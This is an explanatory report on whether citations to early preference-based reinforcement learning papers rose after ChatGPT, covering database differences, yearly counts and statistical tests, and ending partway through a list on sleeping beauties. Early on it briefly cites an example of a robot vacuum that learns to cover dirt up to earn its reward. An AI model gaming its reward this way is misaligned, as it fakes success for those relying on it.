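# Citations to early preference-based reinforcement learning papers before and after ChatGPT

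## Which early papers are in question, and how do they relate to ChatGPT?

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) trains a computer program or robot from comparisons between behaviours, instead of from a numerical reward that somebody wrote in advance. Small academic groups in Europe and the United States developed the first methods between about 2008 and 2016. A closely related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model using a reward learned from human judgements. RLHF became widely known after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In hindsight, the older papers look like precursors of ChatGPT, which raises the question of whether researchers cited them more after it became famous. Nobody appears to have published a bibliometric study of this. The first step is to decide which papers count as precursors, which is not obvious.

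### Learning from comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (a program or robot) moves from state to state by taking actions, and sometimes receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

Somebody has to write that reward. Suppose a robot must carry a glass of water across a kitchen. An engineer might award ten points for arriving, take off one for every second, and take off some more for spilling. The robot will rush and spill if that last penalty is small, and may never leave the counter if it is very large. A badly chosen reward may also let a robot score well without doing its task. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes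 a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward when its camera detects no dirt, and so may learn to cover the dirt up.

A kitchen robot might carry water across the room slowly and spill nothing (run A), or arrive sooner but spill half the water on the floor (run B). Most people who watched films of both runs would immediately say they prefer A, though few could say by how many points. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) uses such choices as training data. The agent produces runs, a person compares them, and an algorithm updates what it has learned about the person's wishes. The improved policy then produces new runs to compare.

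Wirth and colleagues sort the methods by what the algorithm learns from the choices. Some adjust the policy directly, some learn to predict which of two actions a person would prefer in a given state, and some learn a utility function, which gives every run a score that ordinary reinforcement learning can then maximise. RLHF for language models usually takes the third approach, and its practitioners call the utility function a reward model.

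*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF back to PbRL and reports that the two terms originally meant the same thing. The survey treats RLHF as the broader category, which includes numerical ratings, corrections and written comments as well as comparisons, but acknowledges that usage is not settled. The change of name matters for citation counts because none of the early papers has "reinforcement learning from human feedback" in its title, so a newcomer who searches titles for that phrase will miss all of them.

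### From comparisons to scores

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give run A the score *a* and run B the score *b*. The model then sets the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

If the careful run scores 2 and the hasty one scores 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

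Training uses the formula in reverse, starting from the known choices and looking for scores that would make them likely. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the algorithm gave it. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. The algorithm adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. If people compared these two runs a hundred times and chose A in ninety of them, the best-fitting gap between the scores would be the logarithm of 9, about 2.2.

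Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this to short video clips. A neural network predicted a reward for each moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum. For example, the moments of run B might score 1, 1 and −1, with the spill at the end. After enough comparisons between clips with and without spills, the network can learn to predict a low reward for the spill, although nobody pointed it out. The team also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which would turn the 73% above into 71%.

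### The sample of precursor papers

A precursor paper, for the purpose of counting, is a paper from before 2017 on learning behaviour from human preferences or ratings. Nine of them make up the sample:

- Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had a person reward an agent's moves in Tetris while the agent built a model of those rewards and chose the moves it expected the person to reward most; by its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average.
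- Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, tested the same framework in two domains and found that lay users could train an agent without any programmed reward.
- Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, had a robot demonstrate a behaviour, an expert rank it against others, and the robot use the rankings to work out what to try next.
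- Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, trained an agent to rank the actions open to it in each state from most to least promising, where earlier methods had estimated a number for each or picked a single winner.
- Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, added a rule for choosing which run to show the expert next, so that a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two test problems.
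- Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, showed an expert two short runs from the same starting point and inferred from the choices what policy the expert had in mind.
- Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, gave the field a formal framework, motivated partly by an earlier cancer-treatment study whose reward function had put the death of a patient at −60.
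- Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed the existing methods for a workshop and sorted them by whether they give policies a score or only an order.
- Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an evolutionary search that picks the best of a set of candidate policies from nothing but pairwise comparisons of their runs.

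In 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz published a workshop survey and two algorithm papers, one of them *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-based Feedback* (2013), so a reference to "Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013)" could mean any of the three. The sample uses the survey because it is the one Christiano and colleagues cite.

The nine papers are better described as five methods and a survey, because some of them overlap. Fürnkranz and colleagues state in a footnote that the 2011 conference paper by Cheng and colleagues was a preliminary version of their own article, so a later author might cite either for the same idea. APRIL extends the robot-ranking method published a year earlier, and the two TAMER papers present one framework. A rise in all nine citation counts would therefore be weaker evidence than the same rise across nine independent papers.

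This early work also used less human feedback than the later name suggests. The TAMER experiments used human trainers, but the APRIL experiments used a fixed rule in place of the expert. On the cancer problem, the rule selected whichever simulated treatment ended with the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity. Wilson and colleagues also wrote a program to answer the queries, and they pointed out that Cheng and colleagues' method still relied on a known reward function to determine which action was better.

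These groups also didn't share one formula. According to Wirth and colleagues, the two Akrour papers used a ranking method that imposes no penalty once the preferred run leads by a margin of 1, and a steadily growing penalty below that. Wilson and colleagues applied the bell curve's cumulative distribution to how far each run strayed from the policy they assumed the expert had in mind. A modern reward model shares with these papers the loop of showing, comparing and retraining. A modern paper that uses the Bradley–Terry formula has taken it, directly or indirectly, from 1950s statistics, so the formula alone is not evidence that the paper drew on anything in the sample.

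### Why another author might choose differently

Deciding which papers to include takes judgement, most clearly in the case of TAMER. Kaufmann and colleagues credit two 2011 papers, one by Akrour's group and one by Cheng's, with independently introducing PbRL. They place TAMER in an earlier line of work that learned directly from human rewards. Wirth and colleagues see only implicit preferences in TAMER, since the trainer approves or disapproves and never compares two runs. A strict definition of PbRL would therefore exclude both Knox and Stone papers. The sample includes them because RLHF, as people now use the term, also covers ratings, and because it would seem odd to leave the earliest experiments with real trainers out of a search for ChatGPT's precursors.

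Many other papers could have been included in the sample. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, addressed the related problem of inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, learned policies for continuous actions from a small number of preferences. Their paper would fit any definition and is left out only because the sample concentrates on the first wave. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues lists further methods from the same years, including work by Zucker's group on robots crossing rough terrain (2010), by Jain's group on robot arms (2013) and by Sugiyama's group on dialogue control (2012). The dialogue work is closer in subject to a chatbot than anything in the sample. An author with a background in robotics would probably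 pick Jain over Busa-Fekete, which would also be defensible.

The nine papers came from surveys and later reference lists, so the sample leans towards papers that people still remembered. This bias is difficult to remove, whichever papers are on the list. A 2010 workshop paper that had the same idea but no later readers would not have been found. Citation figures for these nine therefore probably overstate how often the early literature as a whole was cited.

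### The dates that matter

The survey that Wirth and colleagues published in December 2017 marks the end of the period. It is not a precursor paper, because it appeared after the cut-off and already discusses the work that changed the field's direction.

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind posted that work in June 2017. They cited several of the precursors and said their own contribution was to scale up the approach. With 700 comparisons from people, their agents did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. With about 900, given in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which had no ready-made reward.

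In early 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied learning from human preferences to language in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three stages. First, the contractors wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. Next, they ranked alternative answers from the model, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning tuned the language model to score well with the reward model. In the ranking stage, as with the kitchen robot's two runs, a person only has to say which of two answers to the same question is better.

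The policies in the APRIL experiments were neural networks with 37 and 397 adjustable parameters, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough to train them. The largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion parameters, and its reward model learned from rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. That result gave other laboratories a good reason to adopt the method about eight months before ChatGPT's release.

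These dates limit what we can learn from a paper's citation trajectory, the number of citations it receives in each year after publication. ChatGPT was available for only about a month of 2022, and almost every paper that appeared that year had a finished reference list before the release. So 2022 counts as a year before ChatGPT, and 2023 is the first year after it. Some papers that appeared in 2023 were already written or under review when ChatGPT came out, so that year's citations are mixed.

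Citation growth that starts in 2018 would suggest the influence of the paper by Christiano and colleagues and of the general expansion of machine learning. Growth during 2022 might be partly due to InstructGPT, but little of it could be due to ChatGPT. Only a change of pace from 2023 onwards would fit the idea that ChatGPT's fame led readers back to the early papers. Even then, yearly totals will not cleanly separate ChatGPT's influence from InstructGPT's, because InstructGPT came out so shortly before ChatGPT.

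## How are citations counted, and why do databases disagree?

Testing whether the pace of citation changed in 2023 requires yearly totals, but databases often give different totals for the same paper. They include different publications and collect references in different ways, so a disagreement does not necessarily mean that one of them is wrong. The differences are likely to be large for the precursor papers, because machine-learning researchers publish much of their work as preprints and conference papers, which are harder to track than journal articles.

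Four databases matter here. Crossref is a non-profit that registers digital object identifiers (DOIs), permanent codes that publishers attach to articles, books and other works. OpenAlex is a free catalogue of research that began with the final data from a discontinued Microsoft catalogue. Semantic Scholar is a search site that the Allen Institute for AI launched in 2015. Google Scholar is Google's search engine for academic work.

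### From a reference list to a count

A database adds a citation in three steps. It indexes the citing work (creates a record for it), obtains that work's reference list, and matches each reference to the record of the work it cites. If any step fails, the database misses the citation. A database's coverage is the share of citing works for which all three steps succeed.

Crossref's *Cited by overview* illustrates the last step with an imaginary article by John Smith in a journal called Good Science. Another publisher deposits a reference list that gives Smith's name and the article's journal, volume, year and page, but no DOI. Crossref's software matches these details to its record of Smith's article and links the reference to it.

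Crossref has the strictest conditions of the four. It counts a citation only when both works have Crossref DOIs and the citing work's publisher has chosen to deposit the reference list. It does not search PDFs or websites for references. According to Crossref's *Cited by participation*, the software accepts any DOI the publisher supplies, and otherwise searches for the closest record and checks it. It cannot match a cited work that has no DOI or has one from another agency, such as DataCite.

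OpenAlex takes in Crossref's records and adds many others. Its *How it's built* page lists DataCite, the preprint server arXiv, thousands of university repositories and more than 50 million free PDFs among its inputs. Its *Citations* page explains that the software takes a work's reference list from the source record if there is one, and can also extract references from the PDF if the work is free to read. The software matches references to indexed works first by DOI, which is highly reliable, and then by title and similar details, which is less reliable. It drops any reference to a work that OpenAlex has not indexed.

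Semantic Scholar relies more on the PDFs of papers. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 50 sources, including Crossref, arXiv, publishers and the site's own web crawler. Software finds the bibliography in each PDF, splits it into entries and looks for papers with similar titles and authors. Because the match doesn't have to be exact, the software can link a misspelt title to the right paper, but it can also link an entry to a different paper with a similar title. In January 2023 the database held about 205 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links.

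Google publishes much less about its method, saying only that Google Scholar's counts reflect what its search robots can reach and read on the web. Its coverage is broad, since even a PDF on somebody's home page may be counted, but outsiders can't easily check why a citation is present or absent.

### What OpenAlex's yearly counts contain

OpenAlex is the most convenient source for tracking a paper's citations over time, because each work's record includes a total and a list of yearly counts. According to OpenAlex's *Attributes* page, the list covers the last ten years and leaves out years with no citations. The yearly counts for a paper from 2008 may therefore add up to less than the total.

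OpenAlex also calculates these figures in advance and stores them. According to its *Counting* page, stored counts usually differ from a fresh search by well under 1%. An older OpenAlex help page, *Why are the counts by year numbers different than what I see*, said that staff refreshed them every few months, so figures copied a few years ago may have been out of date even then.

In a version last updated in November 2025, OpenAlex's record of the 2014 paper by Busa-Fekete and colleagues had a citation dated before the paper's publication and no entry for 2025.

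The early citation could be genuine, since authors often circulate a paper before it formally appears, and someone may have cited that version. It could also come from a wrong date or match. Either way, the entry is more than ten years older than the update, so the list evidently goes back further than OpenAlex's description suggests.

The missing year is a bigger problem. OpenAlex omits years with zero citations, so the gap could mean that nobody cited the paper in 2025. But the list would look the same if it simply hadn't been refreshed. The update date doesn't show which explanation is right, because any change to a record moves that date, according to OpenAlex's *Common attributes* page. A plot of the list as it stands would show citations to the paper falling to zero three years after ChatGPT's release.

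A fresh search avoids most of this. OpenAlex can list every work that cites a given paper and group them by publication year. In *Total works and cites don't match sums in counts by year*, a user did this for all 74 of one author's works and recovered citations from as far back as 2001.

OpenAlex usually dates a paper by the earliest electronic publication date of the most official version it holds, which may be later than the preprint's date. If a team posted a preprint in October 2022 and a journal published it in June 2023, OpenAlex may date the citations the paper makes to 2023.

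### Why this literature is hard to count

Much of the research on RLHF appears on arXiv, at NeurIPS or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). NeurIPS and JMLR papers often lack DOIs, and arXiv registers its DOIs with DataCite, so Crossref's totals leave out a large part of the literature most likely to cite the precursors. For example, the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS, and the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues appeared in JMLR. Unless these papers have Crossref DOIs, Crossref's totals don't include their citations of the precursors.

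Two of the nine cited precursors, the NeurIPS paper by Wilson and colleagues and the 2013 workshop survey by Wirth and Fürnkranz, also appear to lack Crossref DOIs. A comparison that used Crossref would therefore cover only seven papers.

Low coverage would do little harm to comparisons between years if it stayed constant, because every count would be too low by the same proportion. But suppose 100 works cite a paper each year, and the share with Crossref DOIs falls from 60% to 40% as more authors post only on arXiv. Crossref's count would fall from 60 to 40 even though the number of citing works stayed the same. Falling coverage could hide a real rise in citations after ChatGPT.

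Preprints also cause counting errors when a database fails to recognise that a preprint and a published paper are the same work. Semantic Scholar's software groups papers with similar titles, then compares abstracts, author names and other details, but authors sometimes change a title almost completely between versions. If the database splits a citing work into two records, it counts one study as two citations. If it splits the cited work, each record gets only some of the citations, so a reader who finds only one record sees too low a total.

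Adding the two totals together is not quite right either, because it double-counts any work that cites both versions. In an example on Google Scholar's help page, an author merges a version with 27 citations and another with 4, and gets 30 because one paper had cited both. Likewise, the combined total for overlapping papers in the sample, such as the two on TAMER, should count each citing work once.

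### One paper, several totals

Citations to the 2012 article by Fürnkranz and colleagues should be easy to count, because the article appeared in an established journal, *Machine Learning*, and has a Crossref DOI. The table uses five hypothetical citing studies to show what each database would count if its software correctly read every PDF it found.

| Citing study | Crossref | OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar | Google Scholar |
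|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, reference list deposited with Crossref | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Journal article with a free PDF, no list deposited | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| arXiv preprint | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| NeurIPS paper without a DOI | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| arXiv preprint and its retitled conference version, without a Crossref DOI | 0 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| **Total** | **1** | **4 to 6** | **5 or 6** |

The true count is five. Crossref would report one, correctly applying its own rules, while a database that found all five might report six because it counted the last study twice.

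Websites that collect citation counts from elsewhere give 409 for the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues and 126 for APRIL. Those numbers are plausible, but it would be wrong to conclude that researchers have cited the survey three times as often as APRIL without tracing each number to a database and a date.

### How good is OpenAlex's coverage?

OpenAlex does fairly well on journal articles. Haupka (2025), in *Is Semantic Scholar suitable for enriching references in OpenAlex?*, compared the two databases on about 37.5 million articles from 2015 to 2023. He counted the references that each database had linked to another of its own records. OpenAlex had about 983 million (25.5 per article) and Semantic Scholar had about 897 million (23.3 per article). Haupka also cites an earlier comparison in which OpenAlex's numbers were similar to those of Scopus and Web of Science, the two big subscription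 databases.

The overall lead did not hold for every article or publisher. For about 9 million of the articles, Semantic Scholar had linked more references than OpenAlex. OpenAlex had about 11% more for Springer, which publishes *Machine Learning*, but Semantic Scholar had about 14% more for the Association for Computing Machinery, a major computer science publisher. Haupka also found that some publishers had withheld references from Semantic Scholar's data service. Because he matched articles by DOI and left out conference papers and preprints, his results provide little evidence about the literature most relevant to this report.

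A reference count can also be too high. Bal (2026) reported on OpenAlex's user forum, in *Indexed articles are missing from the database*, that some references pointed to records that no longer existed. Gabor Schubert of Stockholm University checked 875 of the affected articles against Crossref and Web of Science, and only about 60 had the same number of references in OpenAlex as in either of the other two. These articles had known faults, so this result is not an estimate of the error rate across OpenAlex.

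Schubert then checked one article by hand. It has 12 references, but OpenAlex gave a total of 16 and listed 14. Half of the 14 pointed to reviews of the books the article cited, and three of the books had two matches each. The first reference was missing. Schubert suspected that the software favoured records with DOIs, which book reviews are more likely to have than the books themselves.

If he is right, citations of some of the precursors may be miscounted. Three papers in the sample share the main title "Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning" but have different subtitles. Two are in *Machine Learning* and have DOIs; the third is the 2013 workshop survey. A citation of the survey could easily be credited to one of the journal articles, though nobody seems to have checked whether this has happened.

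Extra references in a database can produce false citations. Gabor S, in *Publications with many more citations in OpenAlex than in other databases*, found an Indonesian article from 2024 with more than 2,700 citations in OpenAlex and none in Crossref. Most of the citing works were older than the article. An error that large is easy to spot, but a dozen false citations of a paper with 126 citations would probably go unnoticed and could make its citations appear to rise in a single year.

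Crossref makes mistakes too. Crossref's *Improving our reference matching strategy to reduce incorrect citation links* describes about 150,000 false links to Springer Nature works, roughly three-quarters of them created by Crossref's own matching. The errors involved references that gave "1" as the first page of articles without page numbers. Crossref changed its software in January 2026 but has not yet corrected the older links. The journal *Machine Learning* numbers its pages, so this fault probably did not inflate the counts for the two precursor papers it published.

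Crossref's larger problem is missing data. It passed 2 billion citation links in 2026, but close to half of its records still had no reference information or too little to make links.

### Comparing totals safely

All the figures in a comparison should come from one database. Comparing Crossref's total for 2022 with Google Scholar's for 2025 would show a rise for almost any paper, mostly because of the change of database.

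The yearly citation counts for every paper should be downloaded from the same database on the same day, and the date recorded, because databases can add older citations later. When Crossref compared its own snapshots, it found that it had added a large volume of citations between 2019 and 2021 that linked papers already published years earlier. A paper's total could therefore have risen between those years without any new citations.

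Only complete years are comparable. As of December 2026, the latest complete year is 2025, and its count may still rise a little as databases add missing citations. According to Google Scholar, corrections from publishers usually take six to nine months to appear.

For papers with a hundred or so citations, one person could also download the list of citing works and read through it. In a few days, they could remove the duplicates and impossible dates and check doubtful entries against the printed reference lists. Repeating the count in a second database would also help, as long as the two series are kept separate. If OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar both showed growth from 2023, a fault in one database's matching would be an unlikely explanation. The two results would not be fully independent, though, because the databases share sources, including Crossref and arXiv.

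## Did citations to the early papers rise after ChatGPT?

Citations to the 2012 article by Fürnkranz and colleagues, the only early paper with a long yearly series, rose in 2018 but not after ChatGPT's release. The 2014 paper by Busa-Fekete and colleagues also has yearly counts, but they are too low to show a clear trend. No yearly counts have been found for the other seven papers, including TAMER and APRIL, or for Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, although OpenAlex could probably supply them for most of the seven.

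### The yearly counts

These are the counts in OpenAlex's records of the two papers, by the year in which the citing work appeared.

| Year | Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) | Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | – |
| 2013 | 9 | 1 |
| 2014 | 6 | 1 |
| 2015 | 6 | 1 |
| 2016 | 7 | 2 |
| 2017 | 5 | 4 |
| 2018 | 13 | 1 |
| 2019 | 11 | 3 |
| 2020 | 11 | 5 |
| 2021 | 12 | 4 |
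| 2022 | 7 | 2 |
| 2023 | 7 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 | 4 |
| 2025 | 10 | no entry |

The 2012 article also had one citation from 2026, up to April, for a total of 120, and the 2014 paper has 32 in total. Both totals are modest for machine learning, so the yearly counts fluctuate easily. One research group that writes three papers on the subject can shift a year's count by a third.

### Before and after, for the 2012 article

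The comparison uses three periods, with breaks after the paper by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 and after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022. It leaves out 2012, because the article was new, and 2026, because the year was incomplete.

| Period | Citations | Years | Mean per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | 33 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 2018–2022 | 54 | 5 | 10.8 |
| 2023–2025 | 31 | 3 | 10.3 |

The mean rose by about 64% after 2017 and then fell very slightly after ChatGPT. Small counts vary by chance, so we should check how easily chance could produce each difference.

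The first two periods are equally long and contain 87 citations between them, 33 in the first and 54 in the second. If nothing had changed in 2018, each citation would have been equally likely to fall in either period, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 3% of the time. That is fairly good evidence of a real increase, but a single article and a 3% chance are too little to rely on heavily.

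The early papers received 85 citations from 2018 to 2025, and the last three of those eight years came after ChatGPT's release. If the pace had not changed, three-eighths of the citations, or about 32, would have come in those three years. The actual number is 31. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about nine times in ten.

ChatGPT may still have had an effect. With so few citations, the 95% confidence interval for the change after 2022 runs from a fall of nearly 40% to a rise of nearly 50%. The article would have needed about 49 citations in the three years, or 16 a year, for the same test to find a significant increase at the 5% level. A doubling would have been obvious, but the test would have missed an extra two or three citations a year, which may be the most that ChatGPT could add for a technical article from 2012.

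The test also assumes that citations arrive independently, but they often don't, since the same team may cite an article in a conference paper, its journal version and a thesis. Such clustering would normally make the counts vary more from year to year than expected by chance. In 2013–2017 and 2018–2022 they varied less than expected by chance, so the assumption does not seem to have caused much trouble here.

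### How the choice of years can mislead

The article's citations doubled from 7 in 2022 to 14 in 2024, but this is weak evidence of a ChatGPT effect. The 2022 count was the lowest since 2017 and the 2024 count was the highest of any year, while the article had already received 13 citations in 2018 and 12 in 2021. If the true rate had been the same in 2022 and 2024, chance would still have produced a gap of 7 or more about one time in five, and a gap that large is even more likely when the two years are chosen for their contrast.

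The argument for leaving out 2023 is better, since some of that year's papers were written before ChatGPT's release. Without 2023, the later mean is 12 citations a year, compared with 10.8 in 2018–2022. But that is a difference of about two citations over two years, and one at least that large would arise by chance roughly 70% of the time.

Late indexing matters even less. If the 2025 count eventually reached 13, the mean for 2023–2025 would be 11.3, about what the article received before ChatGPT.

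### What the 2014 paper adds

The paper by Busa-Fekete and colleagues averaged 2 citations a year in 2014–2017, 3 in 2018–2022 and 4 in 2023–2024. The last increase followed ChatGPT's release but could easily be chance. The paper received eight citations in 2023–2024, compared with the six or seven expected at an unchanged pace. A gap that large would occur by chance nearly two times in three.

The apparent rise depends on one record's missing entry for 2025, which may be a true zero or an outdated count. If it is a zero, the mean after ChatGPT drops from 4 to 2.7, and the rise becomes a fall.

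Adding the two papers together gives a slightly firmer answer. They received 69 citations in 2018–2022, or 13.8 a year, and 29 in 2023–2024, or 14.5 a year. An unchanged pace would have produced 28 in those last two years. (A work that cites both papers counts twice here, which makes the sum look a little more solid than it is.)

### Why two papers cannot stand for nine

The two papers have too much in common to serve as a sample. Both appeared in *Machine Learning*, and Weiwei Cheng and Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both. Finding one paper makes it easy to find the other, and people who don't read that journal may miss both.

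The papers without year-by-year citation counts had different readers from the two journal articles. TAMER is a natural reference for research on how humans teach machines. Wilson and colleagues published at NeurIPS, which many more people who work on language models follow. Citations to either paper could have risen after ChatGPT while citations to the two journal articles stayed flat. APRIL's reported total of 126 citations is close to the 2012 article's 120, but we can't tell from a total whether the citations came in 2014 or in 2024.

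For TAMER, there is only a loose upper limit on citations. Rankless' *W. Bradley Knox*, an online profile built from OpenAlex data in 2025, gives a total of 958 citations for Knox's 30 listed papers, only two of which are the TAMER papers. The other 28 probably include a widely read 2014 overview of interactive machine learning, since Knox's three co-authors on it, Saleema Amershi, Maya Çakmak and Todd Kulesza, all appear in the profile.

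The profile lists Peter Stone twice among Knox's co-authors, which suggests that OpenAlex holds two records for him. It also lists *Veterinary Parasitology* among the journals in which Knox has published, which may mean that somebody else's work has been added to Knox's record, a risk that Rankless acknowledges.

More seriously, Rankless counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited. This excludes many papers that nobody noticed, which may be reasonable for measuring influence, but it also excludes many good papers that are only a few months old. Yearly counts based on this rule would tend to fall at the end for almost any author, so they would be a poor way to look for an effect that began in 2023.

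### Citation inflation

If citations to the 2012 article had risen from 10 a year to 20 after ChatGPT, that would not be enough to attribute the increase to ChatGPT, because growing fields produce more citations. Bibliometricians call this citation inflation.

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year with 30 references each, for a total of 30,000 references. An older paper that receives one in every 3,000 references gets 10 citations a year. If the field grows to 3,000 papers a year with 40 references each, the total rises to 120,000, and the older paper gets 40 citations a year even though its share of references is the same.

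Research output as a whole changed little just before the 2018 step. OpenAlex's example of a search by publication year shows 9.9 million works from 2015, 10.3 million from 2016 and 10.1 million from 2017. The share of works that were free to read rose from 31% in 2015 to 33% in 2016. This could have raised citation counts slightly, since OpenAlex may find more of the references in free works, but two percentage points could not account for a 64% increase.

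The number of machine learning papers, by contrast, grew quickly. NeurIPS accepted roughly 680 papers in 2017, 2,700 in 2022 and 5,300 in 2025. It averaged about 1,900 a year in 2018–2022 and about 4,200 in 2023–2025. If citations to the 2012 article had grown at the same rate, it would have received about 24 a year after ChatGPT, but it received 10.3. Relative to the number of NeurIPS papers, its citations fell by more than half in the years when learning from human preferences became famous.

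That calculation is rough, because a single conference can grow faster than its field and many of the works that cite the 2012 article probably appeared elsewhere. A count of papers on RLHF would be a more relevant comparison, but no reliable count is available. Searching OpenAlex for the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" and grouping the results by year would exaggerate the growth, because earlier research on the subject seldom used the phrase. Adding "preference-based reinforcement learning" and "learning from human preferences" to the search would help, though somebody would still have to read a sample of the results to see how many were relevant.

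The article's citations jumped from 5 to 13 in 2018, then drifted down to 7 by 2022, while the number of papers at NeurIPS rose by more than two and a half times. Growth in the field should have raised citations gradually and kept raising them, so the jump looks more like the effect of something that happened in 2017. That may have been the paper by Christiano and colleagues in June or the survey by Wirth and colleagues in December, but yearly counts can't separate the two. The counts are also too small to rule out a gradual rise.

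### The need for control papers

A paper's yearly citations typically peak within a few years and then decline, because authors prefer recent references and newer work on the same subject keeps appearing. Growth in the field has the opposite effect. If a paper's yearly citations stayed flat from 2018 to 2025, these two effects may have cancelled out, or citations might have declined if ChatGPT had not brought the paper some new readers.

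Citations to the 2012 article fell to 7 in 2022, stayed there in 2023 and recovered to 14 in 2024. These counts alone are not enough to tell whether ChatGPT reversed a decline or the article just had two slow years.

It could help to compare the 2012 article with control papers of the same age and with a similar early citation record, but on subjects unrelated to preferences. Suppose a group of them averaged 10.8 citations a year in 2018–2022, just as the article did. If the group then fell to 7 a year in 2023–2025, the article's 10.3 would be nearly 50% more than expected for its age and field, and ChatGPT would be a reasonable explanation. If the group rose to 15, the article would have received about 30% fewer citations than its peers. Both outcomes are plausible and would support opposite conclusions, so the lack of a control group is a bigger weakness than the small number of citations.

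No one seems to have compared any of the precursors with control articles. The obvious controls are articles from the 2012 issues of *Machine Learning* that had around 33 citations by the end of 2017. Whoever chooses them should do so before looking at their later citations, since it would otherwise be too easy to pick the ones that give a pleasing answer. Twenty would be a sensible number, because a single control with ten citations a year would fluctuate as much as the article it was supposed to check.

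The subject of the control articles is harder to choose. Other articles on reinforcement learning would be the closest match, but ChatGPT may have raised their citations too, because RLHF made reinforcement learning useful to people who build language models. The comparison would then understate the precursors' gain. Articles on clustering or decision trees would avoid this problem, but those parts of the field may have grown more slowly. It would be best to use both groups and report them separately, because a rise relative to both would be hard to attribute to other causes.

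Citations to surveys create another problem that controls would not remove. A newcomer who wants one reference for the whole early literature can cite the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues or, since 2023, the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues. Either citation acknowledges the early work without adding to the count of any paper in the sample. Interest in the early papers could therefore have grown after ChatGPT while almost all the resulting citations went to the surveys.

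### Where most of the citations went

The paper by Christiano and colleagues has thousands of citations. Paper Digest, a New York company that ranks research papers, places it 15th among NeurIPS 2017 papers, or roughly in the top 2%, in its *Certificate of Recognition* (2026). The March 2026 ranking combines citations in research papers with citations in granted patents, so it doesn't measure academic attention alone. It also doesn't show how many of the citations came after ChatGPT.

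Christiano and colleagues' paper has far more citations than its predecessors. Even if it had only 2,000, that would be more than 16 times the 2012 article's total, in five fewer years.

It also limits how often readers of the famous paper can have cited the older one. The 2012 article received 85 citations from 2018 to 2025. Even if all 85 of those works also cited Christiano and colleagues, which is surely too generous an assumption, they would make up only about 4% of 2,000 citing works, and a smaller share of any larger total. The two totals should come from the same database, but even if a broader count had doubled the figure for Christiano and colleagues, the share would be under 9%.

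The 2018 increase looks small on this scale. The article received 21 more citations in 2018–2022 than in the five years before. If the paper by Christiano and colleagues caused all 21, that is about four extra citations a year.

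## Do the early papers fit the pattern of delayed recognition?

Neither of the two early papers with yearly citation counts shows delayed recognition, a long period of few citations followed by a sharp and lasting rise. The 2012 article by Fürnkranz and colleagues was cited from the start, and citations to the 2014 paper by Busa-Fekete and colleagues never rose much. The other seven papers cannot be tested in the same way without yearly counts.

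### Sleeping beauties

Researchers who study citations call a paper with delayed recognition a sleeping beauty. The name comes from van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, who described such papers by three measures:

- The length of sleep is the number of years after publication in which the paper receives few citations. He searched for sleeps of five to ten years.
- The depth of sleep is the average number of citations a year during that time. He called an average of at most one a deep sleep, and between one and two a less deep sleep.
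- The awake intensity is the number of citations a year in the four years after the sleep. His lowest class started at 21 citations over the four years, a little more than five a year.

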